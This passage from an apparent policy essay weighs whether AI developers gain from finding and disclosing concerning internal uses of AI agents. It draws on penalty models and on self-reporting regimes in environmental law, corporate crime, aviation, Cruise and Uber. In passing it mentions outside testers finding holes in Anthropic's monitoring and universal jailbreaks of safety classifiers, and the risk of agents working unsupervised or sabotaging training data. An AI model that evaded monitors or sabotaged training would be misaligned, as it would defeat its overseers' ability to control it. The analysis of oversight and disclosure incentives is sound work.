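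METR's work with Anthropic somewhat supports this. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), then gave further evidence in writing and in conversation. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A company seems very unlikely to give a journalist all this material.

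Access of this kind can also help the developer directly. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. He found several vulnerabilities that the company's own staff had missed, before anyone hostile had used them. This is the best evidence that a developer can find more weaknesses by telling an outsider about its systems than by searching alone.

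Cotra makes the main case against relying on evaluators' private judgement. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry can't contribute to safety standards without the evidence, and they have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. And if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody else can judge its investigation, which makes it easier for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

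Confidential access has not kept METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. METR also publicly expressed doubts about the early-warning threshold in November. But METR was unusually frank about the limits of its independence, and another evaluator could leave out unflattering claims without disclosing the omission.

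Anthropic requires evaluators to be expert and independent, and it rules out those that own shares in the company. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator without shares still needs the company's permission to evaluate it again. A regulator could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access or choosing the evaluator itself.

Confidential review probably makes developers more candid with the evaluator, though nobody has measured how much less they would reveal without it. Whether the public benefits depends on the contract. An evaluator should be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion, mark every redaction and name any company that leaves early. In the pilot, METR could publish an unfavourable conclusion but could not name a company that left early, and it marked only the redactions it thought highly relevant. A developer with good oversight would lose little by accepting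 all three terms, while one with something to hide would lose much of the protection that confidentiality now gives it.

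## Whether finding a concerning use early prevents enforcement

A developer benefits from finding a concerning use early only if it can fix the use in time and public authorities then treat it more leniently. Some evidence on both points comes from internal whistleblowing systems, which employees use to report misconduct to their own managers.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Because these reports go to managers and not to outsiders, they are a reasonable test of what finding a problem achieves without disclosing it.

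CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), an earlier summary by the same researchers, gives the size of the effect. A company whose use of its internal whistleblowing system was one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. If the system caused the whole difference, a company that would otherwise have paid $10 million would have paid about $8 million.

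Heavy use of internal reporting systems probably didn't cause all of the difference in lawsuits. Heavy users were also more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance tended to use their systems less, so heavy users may have been better run. But if more reports just meant more misconduct, these companies should have faced more lawsuits, and they faced fewer. This modestly supports the idea that managers who hear about problems early can deal with them. The finding may transfer poorly to AI, because employees can report theft or harassment only if they notice it, and there may be no human witness when agents edit training code overnight.

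Finding a problem can also lead to a penalty. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the results, which the state would never have known about without the review, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines.

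If Coors had stopped the emissions it found and not disclosed them, it would probably have faced no fine. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes other companies that corrected problems regulators might never have detected, and received significant fines instead of credit. Several states responded by letting companies keep their self-audits out of court.

California's attorney general can also seek a fine for a past breach of a developer's published framework, even if the developer has since fixed the problem. Finding the problem early shortens the breach and makes an incident less likely. Preventing an incident probably matters more than shortening the breach, because incidents prompted much of the official action against developers in 2026.

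### From finding a problem to reporting it

None of this gives a developer a reason to tell outsiders, and the conclusion that Charnock and colleagues draw covers only identification. To reach disclosure, the argument needs at least one further claim. Four are plausible:

- Outsiders catch weaknesses that insiders miss.
- Companies look harder when they expect to report what they find.
- Authorities are more lenient with companies that report themselves.
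- Concealment costs a company more than the original problem if it comes to light.

Outsiders have caught weaknesses in developers' systems. Besides the METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring, Charnock and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

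In each case, the outsiders were experts with unusual access. A newspaper reader can't find a flaw in a monitoring system from a two-sentence summary, so these examples support telling an evaluator but give little reason to tell the public. Even an evaluator may not see enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change, such as disabling a safety feature, can have large consequences, and that auditors find it very hard to rule out that a company has left out such a change. It suggests paying bounties to whistleblowers who reveal these omissions.

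Developers also choose their evaluators and try to limit what those evaluators publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work.

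Limits on publication hurt the public more than the developer, which can still learn about a flaw privately. The choice of evaluator is a bigger problem for the argument that finding a concerning use early prevents enforcement. A developer that picks an undemanding evaluator may learn nothing new, and it will then have given up some secrecy through disclosure without improving safety.

Less evidence supports the claim that companies look harder for concerning uses when they expect to report them. Charnock and colleagues cite Vinten, Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer (2005), who found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. But an audit happens whether or not the employee has checked the work, whereas a company that must report only what it has found can avoid an awkward report by not looking.

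### When reporting is cheaper than silence

The claims about leniency and concealment both depend on the penalty for reporting, and economists have worked out how low it must be for violators to report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who know they have broken a rule. The authority examines each person with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on anyone it catches. Someone who reports a violation receives a different penalty, *r*, and is not examined. A violator who cares only about the average penalty will report if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

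If a developer has a 20% chance of being detected and would face a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty for not reporting is $200,000. Reporting is financially worthwhile only if its certain cost is at most that amount, which is 80% less than the full penalty.

In this model, a discount that large doesn't encourage more violations, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $200,000 either way. The authority saves money because it has fewer companies to examine. If 100 of 1,000 companies break a rule and all of them report it, the authority can examine 20% of the remaining 900, which is 180 examinations instead of 200. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they replace a 20% chance of a $1 million fine with a known payment.

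The penalty discount needed to encourage reporting shrinks as detection becomes more likely, so a developer that reports a use nobody suspects needs a much larger discount than one that reports after journalists have started asking questions. Regulators therefore have the most difficulty getting the earliest reports, which are the most useful to them.

Reputational damage changes the calculation. Suppose that news of the violation does $300,000 of damage to the developer's reputation, however it comes out. This damage is certain if the developer reports publicly, but has only a one-in-five chance of occurring if it stays silent. In a second case, exposure after silence brings an extra $1 million penalty for concealment and raises the reputational damage to $1 million. The table shows the highest penalty at which reporting would still leave the developer better off. All figures are invented.

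| What the developer faces | Average cost of silence | Highest penalty at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million penalty only | 20% × $1 million = $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The penalty, plus $300,000 of reputational damage either way | 20% × $1.3 million = $260,000 | None, since the damage alone costs $300,000 |
| The same, but exposure after silence costs $2 million in penalties and $1 million in reputation | 20% × $3 million = $600,000 | $600,000 − $300,000 = $300,000 |

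In the middle row, the developer would not report even with complete forgiveness. In the bottom row, complete forgiveness would be enough if the chance of detection was at least 10%, because 10% × $3 million = $300,000.

A confidential report to a regulator would avoid some of the reputational damage and move the developer back towards the top row, but it wouldn't necessarily end the regulator's interest. Kaplow and Shavell assume that someone who reports pays and is then left alone. A regulator that learns of one weakly supervised use may well ask what else the company's agents are doing, and a developer with other problems has to consider that risk when deciding whether to report.

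Kaplow and Shavell also observe that discounts in practice are often modest, even when the chance of punishment is low. The AI laws now in force don't guarantee any. A legislature could add one, but Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies may report minor violations so that the regulator won't look for serious ones. Brundage and colleagues make a related objection to liability shields for AI developers, arguing that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

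Cyber-attacks provide some evidence on how concealment affects a company's value. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld one. If concealment explained the whole gap, disclosure would have the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of exposure was above 0.7 ÷ 3.6, or about 19%.

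Concealment doesn't explain the whole gap. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the same three researchers' summary of their work, concludes that managers disclose the less severe attacks and withhold the worse ones. If the withheld attacks would have cost 1.8% even with prompt disclosure, disclosure would be cheaper only when the chance of exposure was above 50% (1.8 ÷ 3.6). The researchers estimate that managers disclose when investors already think an attack is about 40% likely, so managers seem to wait until investors suspect one.

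It is also unclear whether fixing a use and saying nothing counts as concealment. A court may find that it doesn't if no law required a report and the developer made no misleading statement. The extra penalty in the bottom row applies mainly to developers that lied, broke a duty to report, or kept repeating a promise they knew they had broken.

### Three policies compared

A developer chooses whether to look for concerning uses before it chooses whether to report them. Suppose, without knowing it, a developer has a serious gap in the oversight of its agents. With invented figures:

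- Looking for the gap costs $0.5 million and fixing it costs $2 million.
- An unfixed gap has a 20% chance of causing an incident that costs the developer $40 million. The fix cuts the chance to 2%.
- If the past gap comes to light in some other way, penalties and bad press cost $10 million. The chance of this is 5% if the developer never looked and 10% if it did, because a search leaves documents and witnesses.
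- Reporting the gap costs $3 million in scrutiny, bad press and reduced penalties.

| Policy | Looking and fixing | Expected cost of an incident | Expected cost of exposure | Cost of reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not look | $0 | 20% × $40m = $8m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | $0 | $8.5m |
| Look and fix silently | $2.5m | 2% × $40m = $0.8m | 10% × $10m = $1m | $0 | $4.3m |
| Look, fix and report | $2.5m | 2% × $40m = $0.8m | $0 | $3m | $6.3m |

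With these figures, Charnock and colleagues are right that the developer should look for concerning uses. Looking and fixing saves $4.2 million if the developer stays silent, but only $2.2 million if it reports. Reporting would save more than silence only if it cost less than $1 million or if the chance of exposure rose above 30%.

Outside help could also make reporting worthwhile. Suppose the developer's own fix is poor and leaves a 10% chance of an incident, so silence costs $2.5 million + $4 million + $1 million = $7.5 million. If outsiders who read the report showed the developer how to cut the chance to 2%, reporting would cost $6.3 million and would be the best policy. The developer's gain from outside help therefore depends on how much its own staff have missed, which is hard for them to judge.

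A confidential evaluator might provide the same help more cheaply. If the evaluator cost $1 million and the chance of exposure stayed at 10%, the total would be $2.5 million + $0.8 million + $1 million + $1 million = $5.3 million. A developer acting purely in its own interest would then hire the evaluator without telling the public or a regulator.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to report whatever it finds, and reporting costs $6 million instead of $3 million. Looking, fixing and reporting would cost $9.3 million, more than the $8.5 million cost of not looking. A developer comparing these costs would choose not to look, so the gap the rule was meant to reveal would stay undiscovered.

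### Why a developer might choose not to look

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators already know what they have done, but a developer often has to investigate to find out, which is the situation Pfaff and Sanchirico study. They assume an investigation makes a company easier to catch because it creates a paper trail and gives employees something to leak. In their numerical example, the authority catches 30% of violators that have investigated themselves and 15% of those that have not.

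Suppose a violation does $300,000 of harm and the fine is $1 million. A company that has found the problem and left it alone has a 30% chance of being fined, so it expects to pay $300,000. This equals the harm, which gives the company the right incentive to fix the problem. A company that hasn't looked expects to pay only $150,000.

If a fix costs $200,000, finding and fixing the problem benefits society by $100,000, less the cost of the search. But the company would spend $200,000 to avoid an expected fine of $150,000, so it prefers not to look. A search can also find problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they do. Leaving these alone is reasonable, but the search has doubled the company's chance of paying for them.

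A single fine can't give companies the right incentive both to look for concerning uses and to fix them, because a company that has looked is more likely to be caught. Raising the fine to $2 million would make the expected payment for a company that hadn't looked $300,000, which matches the harm, but a company that had looked would expect to pay $600,000 and might spend far more on a fix than the harm justified.

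Pfaff and Sanchirico's preferred answer is to charge less to companies that have investigated. Since the authority can't easily observe this, it could look at how it caught them. In their example, incriminating documents turn up in 70% of the cases against companies that investigated and 20% of the cases against companies that didn't. For $300,000 of harm, the authority could fine a company $400,000 if it found documents and $2.4 million if it didn't. The expected fines are then:

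- for a company that investigated, 21% × $400,000 + 9% × $2.4 million = $300,000;
- for a company that did not, 3% × $400,000 + 12% × $2.4 million = $300,000.

Investigating no longer raises the expected fine. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculation works only if it is one and one-third times the harm.) A regulator of AI developers could apply the same idea by treating a company's own unflattering test results as a reason for a smaller fine. This would work less well if developers could, with little effort, produce paperwork that looked like an investigation, and AI makes such paperwork much easier to produce.

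They also propose punishing ignorance directly. Under "inverse negligence", a company pays an additional fine when the regulator finds a problem that the company would have fixed if it had looked. Criminal law usually does the reverse and punishes people more severely if they knew. The proposal suits oversight gaps that are easy to find, such as an automated reviewer that went offline for five hours, because any developer that checked its logs would have restarted it. The regulator would have to know roughly what the fix costs, which is harder when the problem lies in how a company does its research.

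Similar incentives already affect computer security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers to limit liability. They suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so other companies never learn from them. There is "no reason to think" that AI will be immune, according to the paper, which recommends that governments make voluntary, anonymous reporting to an incident database as easy as possible.

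Charnock and colleagues' worry about pressure to publish comes from a 2025 METR article. Their main replies are that reviewers can keep unfavourable findings confidential and that the law already requires some disclosures. Confidentiality helps with bad press, but the companies in Pfaff and Sanchirico's work feared regulators and plaintiffs just as much.

The wording of the duty probably matters more. If developers must report only the concerning uses they have found, they benefit from finding none. A question about what share of training-pipeline changes experts reviewed is harder to avoid, because the developer has to measure the share or admit that it hasn't. Charnock and colleagues make this question one of their four priorities, so their framework partly avoids the problem they describe. Their questions about incidents and stress tests are easier to avoid, since a company that runs few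 tests will have few failures to report.

### Lawful uses that people dislike

Kaplow and Shavell's model applies only to violations, and many concerning uses, such as a four-day run in a sealed computing environment, break no rule. Leniency doesn't help a developer with such a use, and the only effect of reporting it would be some damage to the developer's reputation.

A developer might still report to avoid a worse story later. With no fine at stake, this makes sense only if the reputational damage from reporting is no more than the damage from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. At a 20% chance, exposure would have to do at least five times as much damage as a voluntary report. Even the raw figures on cyber-attacks barely reach that ratio, and they overstate the added damage from staying silent.

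There may also be nothing to fix. If the four-day run is harmless, shortening it would slow the research without making anyone safer. The developer can only stop the run, hide it or explain it. Identifying the use early still has some value because it gives the developer time to collect evidence, such as the results of tests with planted flaws. That evidence reassures outsiders only if the developer shows it to them, so finding the use and keeping quiet achieves very little in this case.

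Explaining the use might not prevent enforcement, however. People who object to machines doing research unsupervised may not care how good the monitoring is. Legislators could also respond to an honest report by banning the practice, and the disclosure would then lead to the enforcement the developer hoped to avoid. A developer that expects a ban will stay silent if it thinks the ban would be a mistake, and perhaps also if it fears the ban would be justified.

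### When the fix slows research

The example of the three policies assumed a cheap fix. Some fixes are very expensive, because a developer that makes agents wait for human approval may fall behind its rivals. Suppose the fix costs $12 million in lost research time instead of $2 million. Each policy now costs:

- $8.5 million if the developer doesn't look;
- $0.5 million + $8 million + $1 million = $9.5 million if it looks but leaves the gap open;
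- $0.5 million + $12 million + $0.8 million + $1 million = $14.3 million if it looks and fixes the gap silently.

The developer does best by not looking for concerning uses, so finding them early is no longer in its interest, let alone disclosing them. If it looks, it will know about the gap and leave it open, which is the worst position to defend before a jury.

Closing the gap may still be worthwhile for society. If an incident would do $200 million of harm and the developer would bear only $40 million of it, the $12 million fix still reduces the total expected harm by $36 million, from $40 million to $4 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, are hard to trace or fall on other people. The harm from sabotage of a future model's training data could meet all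 three conditions.

They also warn that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The same pressure applies to internal use, where delaying for testing slows research. Disclosure can add to this pressure, because a developer that reads about its rivals' weaker oversight may decide that its own is good enough. Charnock and colleagues call this a "marginal risk argument" and accept that their framework could encourage it.

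A rule that applied to every developer could remove most of this cost. If $10 million of the $12 million came from falling behind rivals, and the rule made them slow down too, the fix would again cost about $2 million and the developer would want to find the gap. The rule would need to cover rivals abroad to have its full effect. Bengio and colleagues note that countries face the same temptation as companies when they think others are not taking similar precautions.

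## What other industries show about self-reporting

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let companies avoid most of the penalty for a violation if they find it themselves, report it quickly and fix it. Prosecutors and aviation regulators have made similar offers, but no AI law contains one. The results of these policies are the best available evidence on whether early reporting benefits companies, although none of the policies deals with anything quite like a concerning AI use.

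### Environmental violations

An environmental penalty usually has one part based on how serious the violation was and another that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the first part. A company that meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system pays 25% of it. EPA may still collect the savings in both cases. It also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution and not to ask routinely for companies' audit reports.

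To qualify, the company must report within 21 days of discovering the violation, and before the government or a plaintiff would have found it anyway. It must also correct the problem, prevent a repeat and cooperate. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by skipping maintenance and faces a further $400,000 penalty based on how serious the violation is. If it doesn't report the violation and the EPA catches it, it pays $500,000. If it reports the violation and meets all nine conditions, it pays at most $100,000. If it found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions, it pays at most $200,000.

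Two features of the policy would make it less useful to AI developers. First, it lets the regulator take back what a violator saved by breaking the rules. A developer that skips human review saves research time, which could be worth far more than any fine in current AI law, so it would have little reason to report if the regulator insisted on recovering that value. Second, the discovery must be voluntary, which excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. If a statute made developers measure how many training-pipeline changes experts review, a developer that reported a shortfall in that figure would not get a reduced penalty.

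EPA seems to have kept its promise. According to an EPA statement quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. That count leaves out refusals on other grounds, and nobody knows how many violations companies didn't report.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that had reported themselves, and that those companies went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the study, from 2008, found that facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution after they committed to policing themselves, and that regulators scrutinised them less, but it found no such effects at facilities with worse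 records.

Companies choose whether to report, so reporting may not have caused the improvement. A plant manager who has just hired a good safety engineer is likely to report more violations and have fewer accidents, both because of the engineer. Reports still help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, whether or not reporting caused the improvement. The real benefit of reporting for a company is relief from inspection, which AI developers can't yet expect because neither California nor New York routinely inspects them.

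Inspections also seem to prompt self-reporting. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that recent enforcement activity and immunity from prosecution for whatever was disclosed each made facilities more likely to report themselves under the Audit Policy. Short later studied hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves under certain conditions. According to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, watching companies worked better than warning them. A developer that nobody inspects is therefore in the position where EPA would expect the fewest reports.

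### Corporate crime

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) has made its offer to companies steadily more generous. Until 2016, a company that reported a crime could only hope for leniency. A pilot programme for foreign bribery cases then set out criteria, and in May 2025 the department's Criminal Division replaced a presumption against prosecuting companies that met them with a firm commitment. In March 2026, DOJ extended the policy to every kind of corporate crime except antitrust, which has its own leniency programme. DOJ's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* describes three outcomes:

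- If a company reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, DOJ will not prosecute unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits and compensate victims.
- If it cooperates and fixes the problem but falls short of the first outcome, it will usually get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing range.
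- In all other cases, prosecutors decide.

In June 2026, DOJ declined to prosecute the German manufacturer Bosch. Two of its subsidiaries had exported more than $70 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licences. Bosch reported the exports, and DOJ's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* credits the company with prompt disclosure. Bosch agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits.

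But the Commerce Department also fined Bosch $36.2 million, half the value of the exports. According to the department's export bureau, BIS, the two agencies credited part of each other's demands, which left Bosch with about $36.2 million to pay, roughly three times what it had earned from the sales.

Extreme Networks, an American networking equipment maker, reported too late for the first outcome. Its Russian subsidiary had filled 11 orders for a manufacturer of anti-aircraft missile systems. A whistleblower raised concerns in April 2022, and the company investigated, then reopened the investigation after further allegations. A journalist called in October, and the company told DOJ days before the article appeared, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). It paid about $976,000 in fines and forfeiture and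 $1.5 million more to the Treasury, over sales worth less than $500,000.

Bosch therefore paid half the value of the sales in question, and Extreme Networks paid about five times the value of its own. Timing doesn't explain the whole difference, because employees in Russia had deliberately hidden a weapons maker's identity, which is worse than misreading an export rule. The new policy also can't have persuaded Extreme Networks to come forward, because the company did so more than three years before DOJ issued it.

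*The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes four older bribery cases that show how the discounts have worked. The table lists them by year of settlement.

| Company | When it told DOJ | Reduction in the fine |
|---|---|---|
| General Cable, 2016 | In time, but senior executives were implicated | 50% |
| Embraer, 2016 | It did not volunteer the violations | 20% |
| Albemarle, 2023 | About nine months after obtaining evidence | 45% |
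| AAR, 2024 | After foreign media and another source had raised the alarm | 45% |

Albemarle and AAR did almost as well as General Cable because DOJ had doubled the maximum discount for companies that reported late or not at all, from 25% to 50%. By then, a company in their position that reported promptly could have received up to 75%. DOJ has a good reason to reward late cooperation, because it wants the evidence, but doing so also makes waiting less risky.

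Andrews and colleagues, who are lawyers advising companies on this choice, are frank that some clients wait. DOJ may never find out, cooperation is expensive, and even a decision not to prosecute gets published and can set off private lawsuits. A rough calculation shows why waiting is tempting. Suppose a company made $5 million from a crime and faces a fine of at least $10 million:

- If it reports and qualifies for the first outcome, it gives up $5 million.
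- If it stays silent and DOJ catches it, and it then gets the 20% reduction Embraer received, it loses $5 million + $8 million = $13 million.
- Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 5 ÷ 13, or about 38%.

Studies of real bribery cases have not settled whether companies that report themselves pay smaller penalties. Bruce Hinchey compared cases from 2002 to 2009 and found that companies that reported themselves paid slightly more than others, relative to the size of the bribe. Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis controlled for the size of the bribe and the company and found a small benefit that could have been due to chance. Leasure (2016), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the benefits of voluntary disclosure*, examined all the cases with more controls and found that reporting lowered the penalty for bribes below a certain size but made no difference above it.

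Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations?* (2014) explains why Hinchey's comparison can't show whether self-disclosure benefits companies. Companies may report mainly when the evidence against them is strong or the bribery involved senior managers. If companies that reported would otherwise have been fined $10 million each and got 40% off, they would each pay $6 million. Companies with milder cases that didn't report might each pay a full fine of $5 million. The companies that reported would seem to be treated more harshly, even though reporting saved each of them $4 million.

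The data also leave out companies that never reported and never got caught, which matter most to a developer considering staying silent. They also miss the best outcomes for companies that reported, because DOJ rarely disclosed its decisions not to prosecute at the time. It has published such decisions since 2016, so a new study could include them.

Bad publicity may matter less in these cases than companies fear. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, estimated that companies caught bribing foreign officials suffered negligible reputational harm, and on average lost no money on the bribe-related projects even after penalties. An engineering firm's customers may not care much whom it bribed abroad, but an AI company's customers probably care more about whether anyone is watching its models, because they give those models access to their own systems.

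The policy would help an AI developer only in narrow circumstances. It covers crimes, and letting agents work unsupervised is not a crime. Disclosures made only to state governments or civil regulators, such as a summary sent to California, generally don't qualify, though prosecutors may make exceptions for good faith. JD Supra's *The Risks of Rushing In* points out that DOJ cannot bind other federal, state or foreign regulators, as Bosch's fine from the Commerce Department illustrates.

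The agencies can get around this by making the offer together. In October 2026, DOJ and the health department launched a pilot for health care companies that have violated the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Companies that report themselves may pay less than half the usual amount, according to *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026).

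### Pilots and airlines

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, put the reports in a public database and send out alerts about hazards. They return a dated slip to the pilot and keep no record of who wrote the report.

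If the FAA later discovers the violation independently, the agency can still record it, but won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can use the slip to prove they reported it within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

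Under this arrangement, NASA receives the reports and the FAA, which can waive the penalties, has committed in advance to honour a reporter's proof of filing. The system brings in around 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that they can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. A rise in reports about one airport might only mean that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

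AI developers would struggle to get the same anonymity. Hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written a report about a missed altitude, but only a handful of developers could have written one about tens of thousands of agents sharing a company's computing cluster. The aviation system also protects individuals, whereas the risks to a developer fall on the company. A similar system might work better for individual engineers, such as one who accidentally switched off a monitoring system overnight and would otherwise be tempted to say nothing.

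Airlines can report their own violations under a separate programme, in which the FAA waives the fine if a company reports before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. Southwest Airlines used it in March 2007 after discovering that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for more than a week, on 1,451 flights, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline. Two inspectors complained to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year.

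Disclosing the problem wasn't enough to protect Southwest. A developer that told a regulator that part of its training pipeline had gone unreviewed, but kept the agents running, would risk the same outcome. The case also gives developers a reason not to choose whom to tell based on friendliness, since the supervisor's indulgence didn't protect the airline once other people learned of it.

### Cruise and Uber

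It is easier to see what happens to companies that hide things, because the worst cases end up in public records. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told reporters about the human driver and the collision but left out the dragging. In meetings with officials the next day, its staff tried to play the full video, sometimes over a failing internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety agency also omitted it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm blamed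 poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, giving two reasons. It considered the cars unsafe, and it said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Three penalties followed in 2024, and all of them punished the reporting:

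- $112,500 to California's utilities commission, for withholding information about the crash;
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, for incomplete crash reports;
- $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

These add up to about $2.1 million. Press reports put the settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million, so the crash cost more in direct payments than the concealment did. Both amounts were small compared with the loss of the business. Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company laid off about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion.

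No one can say how much of that loss came from the concealment, since the department might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone. But Cruise spent the following weeks explaining why it hadn't mentioned a software fault, when it could have explained the fault and offered a fix on the first day. Its account of the crash was accurate but incomplete, like a high-level summary that describes the safeguards but omits their failure.

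Uber deliberately concealed a data breach. In November 2016, two hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers and demanded money. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, and Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency about the company's security ten days before he learned of the new one. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later.

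Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia over a data breach. Their main complaint was that Uber had failed to notify drivers whose licence numbers were stolen. European regulators distinguished more clearly between the breach and the failure to report it promptly. Britain fined Uber £385,000 for weak security, while the Netherlands fined it €600,000 for reporting late. US prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, partly because its new managers had investigated and disclosed the breach.

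In October 2022, however, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. He argued on appeal, among other things, that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there had been no crime to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions.

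Silence alone would not have been misprision, which requires an active step, such as the false statement in the agreements. Uber also had a legal duty to notify people whose data had been stolen, while a developer that quietly fixes a lawful use may have no such duty. The danger is greater during an open investigation, such as the Federal Trade Commission's current inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. An employee who misled the agency about what the companies' agents had done could face the same obstruction charge as Sullivan.

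The two cases make hiding something look worse for a company than it is on average, because successful concealment leaves no record. They also involve harm to outsiders, who had their own reasons to want the facts, while a concerning AI use may have harmed nobody.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

Companies can also avoid reporting without hiding anything. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law does not punish them for a bad result.

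To test compliance, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Eighteen employers, about 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants a tool is in use.

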